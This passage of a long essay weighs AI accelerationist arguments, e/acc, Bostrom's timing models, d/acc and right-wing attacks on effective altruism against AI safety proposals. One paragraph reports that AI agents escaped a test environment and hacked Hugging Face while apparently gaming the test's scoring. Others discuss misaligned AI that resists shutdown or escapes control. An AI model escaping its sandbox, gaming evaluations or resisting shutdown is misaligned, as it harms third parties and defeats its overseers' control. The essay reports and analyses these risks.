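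His account of the principle's origin is doubtful, since legal scholars usually trace it to West German environmental policy of the 1970s, which dealt largely with air pollution. High costs also ended many American reactor projects. But his claim about the harm is better supported. Countries that built fewer reactors generally burned more fossil fuel, and coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl.

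Past false alarms are weaker evidence about extinction than about other harms. People can look back on earlier technologies only because none of them killed everyone, so they would see no past extinction whether the risks had been tiny or large. Andreessen concedes part of this when he says a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about.

### An ethics drawn from physics

The e/acc movement offers a stranger reason for speed. Verdon announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He recalls in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of an online conversation, that he and his friends bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and a wider "hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control others' lives.

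In July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to derive the movement's programme from thermodynamics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the idea that matter in a steady flow of energy, such as sunlight, can rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy and give it off as heat. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, or roughly disorder. In their view, life spreads because it does this well. Intelligent life does it better because it can find new sources of energy, and a market economy does it better still because it directs resources to whoever can use them. They therefore call capitalism a form of intelligence, and they want people to follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow.

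This takes England's work much too far. His results concern particular systems continuously driven by an outside source of energy, and they don't show that the universe favours large civilisations. A forest fire turns stored energy into heat much faster than a living forest does, but that isn't a reason to burn forests.

Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't establish what we should do. As the philosopher David Hume pointed out in the 18th century, we can't work out what should happen from facts about what happens alone. A reader's comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about where the nutrients will go, but that is no reason to let her die. Verdon could add a value, for example that it is good for the universe to contain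 more intelligence. His argument would then depend entirely on that value, and people who care more about their families could reject it.

The e/acc argument is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's. He wants to save human lives, and he says that people will always be the masters of their technology. Verdon and his co-author say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they don't mind whether the minds of the future are human. An AI that replaced humanity and settled other star systems might count as a success for them, but it would be a disaster for the people Andreessen wants to save. Verdon and his co-author dismiss the worry that the replacements would be unconscious, saying that conscious minds will outcompete "zombie" ones, but they offer little evidence for this.

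Accelerationists also argue, without relying on thermodynamics, that no central authority understands a complex society well enough to steer it, so civilisation learns faster when many people try different things. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Andreessen makes a similar case for markets, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek. This is a good argument for experiments whose failures stay small, but it doesn't extend to experiments that could kill everyone, because natural selection requires survivors.

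### What a year of delay costs

Andreessen doesn't estimate how many deaths caution would cause, but a rough estimate is possible. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, a safety rule that delayed it by a year would result in 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Extinction would kill all 8 billion. If the extra year lowered the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, it would save 60 million lives on average, as many as were lost to the delay. With any larger reduction, the delay would save more lives than were lost.

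AI is very unlikely to prevent every death, and the reduction needed falls in proportion to the share it could prevent.

| Share of deaths AI could prevent | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk that repays it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.0075 percentage points |

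A shorter delay would also lead to fewer deaths. If a company had to wait a month for safety test results, the break-even reduction in risk would be about 0.06 percentage points, even if AI could prevent every death.

If AI were delayed by a year, every cure it led to would arrive a year late, and the loss would eventually add up to a full year of the deaths that AI could prevent at its best. Few of these deaths would come at first, because new cures need years of clinical trials, but that does little to reduce the eventual total. The loss shrinks only if researchers would have found the same cures without AI.

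The calculation should also count the lives saved by speed only in futures where AI doesn't kill everyone, since a patient whom AI cures gains little if it then does. This correction favours caution. If the chance of extinction at launch is 20%, the reduction in extinction risk that a year's delay must achieve to break even falls from 0.75 percentage points to about 0.6.

This argument doesn't depend on longtermism, because the calculation includes only people alive today. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations would accept a delay for a smaller reduction in risk. But the same arithmetic limits what cautious people can reasonably ask for. If AI could prevent every death, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 7.5 percentage points to be justified, and a permanent ban would deny everyone now alive any extra years AI medicine could have given them.

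### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work on existential risk shaped longtermism, has weighed speed against safety twice, with quite different results. In 2003 he estimated that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Even so, he put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a million years would waste only a tiny part of what they could support, whereas extinction would waste all of it. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

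This "astronomical waste" argument depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom said at the time that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those people could die of old age while waiting.

More than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out what that second person should want. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He notes that without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else will eventually die too.

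In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everybody's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that AI kills everyone as soon as it is launched. Launching it then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

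The 97% figure supports the accelerationist case less than it seems to. It compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, and hardly anyone has to make that choice. It also depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would set the limit at 33%. Critics of the paper have pointed out that the formula would also justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would accept that, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something important.

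Bostrom's advice becomes more cautious once he includes the option of waiting. He argues that people should usually launch as soon as possible if the initial risk is low, but that if it is higher, they should wait for safety research to reduce it, typically for less than ten years. Waiting is pointless if safety research progresses very slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it progresses very fast. He also argues that old, sick and poor people would generally want an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable people, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

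In a more detailed model, safety researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop it quickly and pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom's timing models generally overstate the deaths during a pause of a year or two by a factor of about three. For simplicity, they give everyone the same risk of death before superintelligence arrives, 1 in 40 each year, to match 40 years of remaining life. The actual rate is about 1 in 130, because most people alive today will die decades from now.

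*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also deliberately leaves out future generations. In the forum version, Bostrom cautions that choosing the best date all things considered would require including important factors that he omits. He has not withdrawn his 2003 argument, and someone who gave weight to both arguments would probably wait longer than is optimal in the new models.

### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

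Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, published an essay on techno-optimism in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, and Roberts (2023) quotes him as saying that it would be "deeply good" for humanity to expand to the planets and stars. But Buterin thinks it matters which technologies people speed up. He calls his view d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants faster progress on things that protect people, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, so that defenders stay ahead of attackers.

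Buterin also worries about who would control AI. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, he complained that both sides had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He has a point about both, because licensing could leave advanced AI to a few approved companies, and an unregulated race could leave it to the few that can afford the largest computers.

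Andreessen has already accepted part of the case for defence. Apart from a Chinese victory in the AI race, the only danger he takes seriously in the June essay is that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He wants to enforce existing laws against them and make "major efforts" to use AI to defend against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Buterin would go further and put defensive technology first, whereas Andreessen wants every kind of AI developed as fast as possible.

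Some effective altruists also liked Buterin's essay. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice, interviewed him about it at length. The host said he particularly liked the essay, and the episode promoted a start-up programme based on the essay's idea. The scientist Michael Nielsen admired how the essay combined ideas that people usually think of as opposed (Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*).

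The weak point of d/acc is its reliance on learning from mistakes. Buterin takes comfort from the fact that people largely brought smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer under control after noticing the damage. Those problems grew over years, and humanity survived them long enough to respond. If a superintelligence escaped control, people might not get a second attempt, and it could be good at defeating the defences they built. So d/acc seems a better defence against terrorists using AI than against an AI that nobody controls.

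### How likely, and would delay help?

Many of the people Andreessen describes as enemies of growth want the same future he does. He hopes for 50 billion people or more on Earth, and then for settlements on other planets. Bostrom assumed in his 2003 argument that settling the galaxies would be wonderful. He says that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity prepare for it. A person who expects tens of billions of people to live good lives in space has more reason than most to fear extinction, because it would prevent those lives.

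The two sides mainly disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much of the danger a delay would remove. Assuming AI could prevent every death, if the risk of extinction is below 0.75%, a one-year delay would be expected to lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed all of the risk. Andreessen believes the risk is close to zero, so his opposition to delay makes sense given that belief. If the risk is 10%, a one-year delay would need to remove only about a thirteenth of it to save as many lives as it lost.

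Accelerationists have a stronger argument when they doubt that a delay would lower the risk at all. Andreessen argues that China would not wait for the United States, and that a real ban would need something like a world government watching every computer. Bostrom adds other ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when it ended. A pause that came too early could also seem pointless afterwards and make people unwilling to try again. In any of these cases, people could die because of the delay, and the risk of extinction could rise as well.

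But delay can also give researchers time to find out whether a system is dangerous. In Bostrom's models, it helps most when researchers can study the finished system and the people in charge will hold it back if it fails its tests. By that reasoning, the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would probably have come too early to improve safety much. A rule that let someone stop a dangerous system just before its release could improve safety far more with a much shorter delay.

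## The political, moral and religious objections

A rule that blocks the release of dangerous AI systems has to give somebody the power to block them, and many critics on the right object to the people they expect to hold that power. Their objections are political, moral and religious, and a person could accept much of what they say and still think AI is dangerous.

### Rule by a self-chosen few

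Sankar (2026) made the political argument in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay published on 14 September 2026 in *The Free Press*, an American online publication. He calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse", describes its adherents as "the Leninist vanguard of the algorithmic age", and says they want to restrict Americans' access to the most important technology of the century. According to The Free Press Journal, an unrelated Indian newspaper, *The Free Press*'s editors presented the essay as a counterweight to warnings they had just run from writers including the historian Niall Ferguson and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

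Lenin argued in 1902 that workers left to themselves would only demand better pay and conditions. He wanted them to be led by a party of professional revolutionaries who understood where history was going. Sankar compared effective altruists to that party in a post on X, which Yáñez-Richards reported for the Spanish news agency EFE. Sankar argued that effective altruists claim special knowledge of humanity's probable course, much as Lenin's party did of history's inevitable one, and that both conclude an enlightened few must restrain everybody else for their own good.

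Sankar's argument has roughly five steps:

1. Effective altruists claim to foresee humanity's future better than other people do.
2. They claim that other people, if left free to develop AI, may cause a catastrophe.
3. They conclude that they may restrain those people, with or without their consent.
4. When Lenin's party reasoned this way, it brought despair and decline.
5. Americans should therefore refuse to let effective altruists decide how AI develops.

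People outside the right also doubt the claim to foresight. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists deferred to Coxon, who is 27, on the assumption that the people who make a technology must know best. The complaint is fair, because building a system doesn't make anyone good at predicting its effect on the world. But the warning requires less foresight than Sankar suggests, because it is about a risk rather than a certainty. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

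*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial that the Hindustan Times reprinted, argues that uncertainty makes people less dogmatic but not always less demanding. It praises effective altruists for predicting AI's rapid progress and calls the attacks on them "too crude". But it warns that extinction is so terrible that, in crude moral arithmetic, even a small chance of it outweighs the needs of people alive today. Somebody who reasons this way can demand as much obedience as somebody who is certain.

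The first two steps also describe most regulators. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration claim to judge new medicines better than patients can, and they keep some off the market because they think people would otherwise be harmed. If those two steps were enough to condemn effective altruists, they would also be enough to condemn drug and aviation regulators. A strict libertarian might accept that conclusion, but most Americans wouldn't.

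So the argument depends on the third step, which concerns consent. Congress gave the drug regulator its powers and can take them away. Lenin's Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote in Russia's election of November 1917 and shut down the elected assembly after it had met for one day. AI safety groups have mostly asked legislatures to pass laws, which later legislatures can repeal. The groups also lack a Leninist party's discipline. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP it was good that effective altruism had no leader, even if its story sometimes went untold as a result.

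The public also seems willing to accept safety rules, which makes it hard to describe them as something a vanguard would impose on the country. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz quotes the Democratic pollster David Shor, who found that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action on AI, even after hearing about the risk from China. Mowshowitz supports such action, but he suspects that some of the shift in opinion would fade once people thought more about the subject.

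Sankar's comparison works better against the companies that build AI. According to The Economist's editorial, effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed people who understood the dangers should control the technology, and many in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with it. Voters never approved that plan, and it may have backfired, since more laboratories meant more competition and probably faster progress.

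Two days after his essay appeared, Sankar said on Fox News that effective altruists were obsessed with creating "a machine god", as quoted in Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). Some founders of AI companies hope to build something close to that, but Yudkowsky wants nobody to build it, so the accusation can't apply to everyone Sankar has in mind. Sankar also said that the "doomsday cult" had been predicting the end of humanity since before AI existed. But researchers named the field in 1956, and Yudkowsky's circle began warning about it in the early 2000s, about a decade before effective altruism had a name.

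Sankar's own employer, Palantir, said in a 22-point manifesto published in April 2026 that "the engineering elite of Silicon Valley" has an obligation to help defend the nation. Gazetteer SF's *Reading Palantir* reports that the manifesto also calls for the return of the military draft. A draft would restrain far more Americans than a safety test for AI models would. In *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, Karpf (2026) dismisses the document as a sales pitch from a company that wants to be the main weapons manufacturer of the next century.

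Sankar could reply that a contractor serves an elected government, which is free to ignore its advice, whereas Anthropic tried to limit what the military could do. Dobrygowski (2026), in *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play*, says the Anthropic case is about this question of who decides what is right when the military uses AI. The reply is good but incomplete. A safety group that asks Congress for a law is also offering advice that an elected government can ignore, and a supplier that turns down a contract leaves the government free to buy from somebody else.

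### Family, country and strangers

The moral objection is that effective altruists care about the wrong people, or at least put them in the wrong order. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* says the movement puts "utility" above "ordinary moral obligations", such as those to family, God and country. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) says it asks Americans "to care less about america". Sankar complains that effective altruists see no reason to put the United States, or even humanity, first.

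The philosopher Bernard Williams made a version of this objection that had nothing to do with AI. He imagined a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moralist who weighs consequences might allow him to save her because the world goes better when husbands look after their wives. Williams thought that a man who needed this justification had "one thought too many", and that he ought to save her because she is his wife.

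Christians have argued about the same question for centuries. Thomas Aquinas taught that charity has an order and that we owe more to those closest to us. In January 2025 JD Vance used this idea to defend the administration's immigration policy, saying that people should love their family first, then their neighbours, their community and their fellow citizens, and only then the rest of the world. Pope Francis replied in a letter to the American bishops, citing the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helped a stranger from a hostile people. Singer's drowning child thought experiment closely resembles the parable, though neither Vance nor Francis was discussing effective altruism.

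In his 2002 book *One World*, Singer argued that parents may favour their own children because children do better when particular adults love them, so even an impartial observer would want parents to be partial. He thought that most favouritism towards fellow citizens was much harder to justify. Williams would say that a parent who needs an impartial reason to favour their own child has "one thought too many". Singer's own life also suggests that his theory doesn't fully account for family loyalty. When his mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he helped pay for expensive care, knowing that the money could have saved many strangers. He told *The New Yorker* in 1999 that the question was harder than he had thought.

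Effective altruists ask for much less than Singer's theory requires. The Giving What We Can pledge matches a traditional church tithe and leaves members 90% of their income to spend on family. Moderate patriotism is also compatible with buying the bed nets. GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, whereas American agencies will approve safety rules that cost around $13 million per life saved. At those prices, someone who valued one American life as much as a thousand foreign lives would still do better to buy nets. There are surely cheaper ways to save American lives, so the true gap is smaller. But a critic who rejects the nets has to say that duties to compatriots come first at any price, and most people who give to foreign disaster appeals don't believe that.

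Singer answered the administration directly in a column for Project Syndicate. In the Spanish version, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he says that the attacks misunderstand a movement that aims to save lives, reduce suffering and prevent catastrophes. He cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, in which 61% would have put the movement's resources into relieving the present suffering of people and animals. Only 35% would have put them into long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He concedes that concern about AI has grown a lot since then.

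The White House memo also brought up some of Singer's most controversial views again, and Dossier brings up his view that newborn babies don't have the same claim to life as self-aware people. Singer objects that such views have nothing to do with effective altruism and that the memo doesn't show they influenced it. He is right about infanticide, since a person can buy bed nets and still find his view of it appalling. But his views on animals plainly did influence the movement.

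### Shrimp over families

The memo's phrase "shrimp over families" refers to a small group of effective altruists who try to make shrimp farming less cruel, for example by persuading producers to stun the animals before killing them. They choose shrimp mainly because people farm and kill so many. DataRepublican's critical account, *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, gives a figure of between 400 billion and a trillion a year. If shrimp can suffer even slightly, the total suffering could be enormous.

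DataRepublican adds that the research group Rethink Priorities gave three chickens, or 32 shrimp, the same "moral weight" as one human. In January 2023 the group's Moral Weight Project, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, did publish median estimates of 0.332 for chickens and 0.031 for shrimp, on a scale where a human scores 1. That works out to about three chickens or 32 shrimp per human, but the estimates measure something much narrower than the worth of a life.

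The researchers estimated each species' "welfare range", the difference between the best and the worst that an animal can feel at any one time. They looked for evidence of about 90 traits, such as whether an animal will give something up to avoid pain, and combined the results using several theories of how those traits relate to feeling. They then reduced each estimate to allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing. A score of 0.031 means that a shrimp's estimated welfare range is about 3% as large as a human's.

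An animal's capacity for welfare also depends on how long it lives. A farmed shrimp lives for about six months and a person for about 80 years. If both used the same share of their welfare range throughout their lives, about 5,000 shrimp lives, rather than 32, would contain as much welfare as one human life.

Even that figure wouldn't measure what a life is worth. Fischer's team assumed for the project that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, and that equal amounts matter equally in any species. They left out everything else that might make a person's life valuable, including rights, relationships and plans for the future. Someone could therefore accept all of the study's estimates and still choose to save one child over any number of shrimp.

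The estimates are also extremely uncertain. The study's 90% range runs from 0.002 to 0.869 for chickens and from zero to 1.149 for shrimp, the top of which is higher than the human score. Such estimates can suggest that shrimp deserve some attention, but they are too uncertain to support a precise exchange rate between species.

DataRepublican acknowledges that Rethink Priorities doesn't claim to be setting "absolute worth ratios", but concludes that effective altruists do not necessarily see themselves as humanity's advocates. This is partly true. The project's name makes it easy to think that it sets such ratios, and anybody who accepts its assumptions must accept that enough animal suffering could outweigh a human's. Singer's survey doesn't show how many effective altruists would act on that, because its 61% figure combines people with animals.

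The Economist's editorial argues that when reasoning leads somewhere intolerable, one of the steps must be wrong, and that effective altruists enjoy such conclusions too much. Effective altruists can reply that many respectable people once found the abolition of slavery intolerable. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest rechecking an argument that leads to a strange conclusion before spending much money on it. The memo does no such checking, and it leaves out the families the movement has helped most. Malaria mainly kills African children under five, so most of the families saved by the bed nets are African rather than American.

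### Handing the lead to China

Some critics make the charge of disloyalty in practical terms, arguing that slowing AI down would help China. Trump has said that resistance to data centres benefits only China, according to Yáñez-Richards. An undated column on Townhall calls effective altruists a "direct and undeniable threat" to American leadership in AI.

Greenfield (2026) points out in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats* that Senator Bernie Sanders held an AI safety event at the Capitol with Chinese professors who had worked on their country's AI policy. The Future of Life Institute took part and has also offered funding for doctoral research on joint American-Chinese governance of AI. These contacts don't show that anyone is working for Beijing. Americans who want an agreement with China have to talk to Chinese experts, as American scientists talked to Soviet ones about nuclear weapons.

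The underlying worry is still reasonable, because Chinese companies would catch up if only American companies slowed down. How much this matters depends on the length of the delay and the size of the lead. A country that is nine months ahead can spend three months on safety tests and remain six months ahead, but a two-year pause would put it behind. Many safety advocates answer that they want China to slow down too, but the strength of that answer depends on how well others can check whether China has done so.

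Advocates of caution have also supported limiting exports of advanced chips, which probably does more than any other policy to preserve the American lead. In April 2025, Anthropic asked the US government to tighten those limits and to watch even the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. HK01's *起底Anthropic（一）*, a hostile commentary published in Hong Kong, describes this request and portrays Anthropic as a fanatical enemy of China that wants permanent American dominance. That portrayal contradicts the Townhall columnist's view of whose side the company is on.

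Meanwhile, the administration loosened the limits. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Sacks has defended chip sales by arguing that they keep other countries dependent on American technology. He may be right, but an official who thinks China can safely buy advanced American chips is in a weak position to object that a few months of safety testing would help China.

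Singer thinks the rivalry makes cooperation more necessary. He accepts that no company or country wants to fall behind, and says this is why slowing AI down worldwide is so hard. He accuses Trump of making cooperation impossible by turning AI safety, like climate change before it, into a partisan issue.

### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel's objection is religious. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, will gain power over the world shortly before its end. *The Washington Post*, which obtained recordings, quoted him as saying that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg. He has returned to the subject in later talks.

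Thiel explained his reasoning in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*. He grants that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could be very dangerous, but he fears a tyrannical world government more. He thinks frightened people will look for an authority strong enough to control these technologies everywhere, and that only a world government could do it. Such a government would have no rivals, and its opponents would have nowhere to flee, so it could become a permanent tyranny.

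In 1946, American atomic scientists used the slogan "One world or none" to mean that humanity had to unite or perish. Thiel restates this choice in Christian terms, as one between the Antichrist and Armageddon, and he wants to find a narrow path that avoids both.

Thiel takes "peace and safety" as the Antichrist's slogan. The phrase comes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, which warns that sudden destruction will come when people are saying it. Thiel got his interest in the *katechon*, a mysterious force in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians that holds the Antichrist back, from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933. René Girard, who taught at Stanford when Thiel was a student there, gave him the idea that people imitate one another's desires, fall into rivalry and then restore peace by uniting against a scapegoat.

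He also uses two novelistic accounts of the Antichrist, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a brilliant humanitarian wins over the world by promising peace. Thiel told Douthat that both stories have a plot hole, because they never explain why everyone submits. He thinks people would submit out of fear, because the Antichrist would take over by talking "about Armageddon nonstop". On this view, people who warn about existential risk are preparing the way for the Antichrist, even if they mean well.

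Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is probably the text that best supports Thiel's fear. Bostrom imagines humanity inventing something that lets almost anybody destroy a city. He argues that surviving this might require constant surveillance of everyone and a much stronger global government. He presents these measures as dangerous and doesn't recommend introducing them now. A few campaigners go further. Greenfield quotes the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which wants a global organisation with "exclusive control over all potentially dangerous AI research, facilities, and source materials".

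### Replies to Thiel

Christians have good reasons to be wary of Thiel's identification of the Antichrist. The First Letter of John, one of the few biblical texts that use the word "antichrist", says that many antichrists have already come, and defines them as people who deny that Jesus is the Christ. It doesn't mention world government or opposition to science. Augustine admitted that he didn't know what Paul meant by the force that holds the Antichrist back. Later Christians confidently but wrongly identified various popes, Napoleon and several 20th-century dictators as the Antichrist.

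The Catholic catechism describes the Antichrist's deception as a false messianism in which man glorifies himself in place of God. That could describe a world government that promises safety, but it fits people who promise that technology will defeat death at least as well. Thiel has funded research into extending life for many years. Girard thought that the Gospels expose the habit of blaming a community's troubles on a chosen victim, and naming a young climate activist and a writer on AI as models for the Antichrist looks a lot like that habit.

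Readers who don't believe in the Antichrist can still take the argument about world government seriously and test it against history. In 1946, scientists presented the choice as one world or none. That year the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Decades of fear of nuclear war led to test bans, inspections and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but not to a world state. There has been no nuclear war so far, though luck may explain part of that. Fear of a catastrophe evidently doesn't have to end in global tyranny, and governments can agree to limit a dangerous technology without merging.

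People who study existential risk also fear a permanent tyranny, but they mostly disagree with Thiel about how it might arise. The first government or company to control a superintelligence might be able to dominate the world without any treaty, and faster development wouldn't prevent that.

Douthat raised a similar problem in the interview. Thiel has invested in AI, surveillance and military technology, and Douthat suggested that an Antichrist who wanted to stop technological progress might be happy with what Palantir had already built. Thiel answered that he obviously didn't think he was helping the Antichrist. But under his own theory, people can serve the Antichrist without meaning to, so his good intentions don't rule that out.

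Other religious critics on the right reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Thiel's. The Blaze's *‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive* (2026) accuses the "doomers" of trying to create an evil god and then asking for "planetary governing control" to save everyone from it. It praises Vance for a simpler answer: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop!" That is a fair response to a company that builds what it claims to fear. Yudkowsky has been telling AI companies something close to this for years, and Thiel's lectures treat him as a model for the Antichrist because of it.

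## What effective altruists and AI safety groups want

Yudkowsky's demand that AI companies stop is among the most drastic in the AI safety community. Most members ask for much less, and many effective altruists ask for nothing about AI. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, an interview with Mounk, MacAskill calls the movement's basic idea uncontroversial but is much less certain which causes should come first. So someone can be a committed effective altruist and still think the fear of AI is overblown.

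### The argument for concern

The argument starts from the claim that companies may build AI systems more capable than people. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that one will eventually surpass humans. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, had objected that intelligence isn't a single quantity that keeps going up. He argued that any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

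Pinker is right that no machine will know everything, but an AI could still be dangerous if it were much better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion. Alexander's argument is weaker on timing, because trends can slow down and "at some point" could mean three years or fifty.

Developers also can't yet make sure that such a system would do what they intend. They train an AI model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its answers score well. They then have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned to pursue. An AI with a slightly wrong goal could be dangerous without any malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off.

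In a small example from July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

In a newsletter, Singer cites such hacks as evidence that effective altruists were right to warn, a decade ago, that AI might not follow our wishes. The hacks do support that warning. But Singer also says "misaligned" means prone to want to destroy humanity. Researchers use the word much more broadly, and nothing the agents did suggests they are prone to want that.

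Competition makes it harder to wait for a solution. A company that spends an extra year on safety may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and governments reason the same way about rival countries. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Altman and Amodei both acknowledged at the UN Security Council in September that no company or state could manage the risks alone, and that they supported international safeguards.

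All this is urgent because people who lost control of a superintelligence might never get it back. That possibility is reason to take serious precautions even if a good outcome is more likely than a catastrophe.

Some of the best-known people who accept this argument came to it from outside EA. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, has been warning about the danger since 2023. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by about 30 governments, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI without goals of its own. Open Philanthropy was among LawZero's early donors, so his work has received some EA money, but he was already warning about the danger before then. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the award, thinks the fear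 is badly exaggerated. Experts in neural networks therefore disagree, but because two of the three prizewinners share the worry, it is hard to dismiss it as the belief of a single movement.

### From disclosure rules to a treaty

The mildest demand is for disclosure. Encode AI, a student-founded advocacy group, co-sponsored SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. The law makes the largest developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report safety concerns. It doesn't let the state block a model, so a company with a poor plan can comply by publishing and following it.

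Because disclosure leaves companies to report on themselves, other groups want outsiders to check those reports. METR tests models and studies companies from the inside, by invitation. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026 to promote independent audits, in which auditors would see information that companies keep from the public. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show that an evaluator can prove little to the public when the company decides what to release.

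Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants developers to pay for the harm they cause. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes strict liability for systems that combine high intelligence, broad abilities and autonomy, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Makers of narrower tools would face lighter rules. Liability would give companies a reason to build safer products without an official approving each one, which might appeal to people who distrust regulators. But it couldn't compensate anyone after human extinction, and a smaller disaster could bankrupt a company before it had paid its victims. Aguirre therefore also wants to limit the computing power developers use.

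Other proposals aim to slow the race. Amodei's September essay called on companies to coordinate on a slower pace, though critics question his commercial motives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that protesters outside Anthropic's office had already made a similar request in March 2026, asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does too. Such a promise commits a company to little until its rivals make it as well, but it would show which companies were willing to stop.

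Companies that agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law, which is one reason to involve the government. The July letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to slow "the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The nonprofits Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards gave the letter organisational support, according to *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. That article is a hostile investigation in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Thiel co-founded.

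In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and there was strong public support for doing so. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement.

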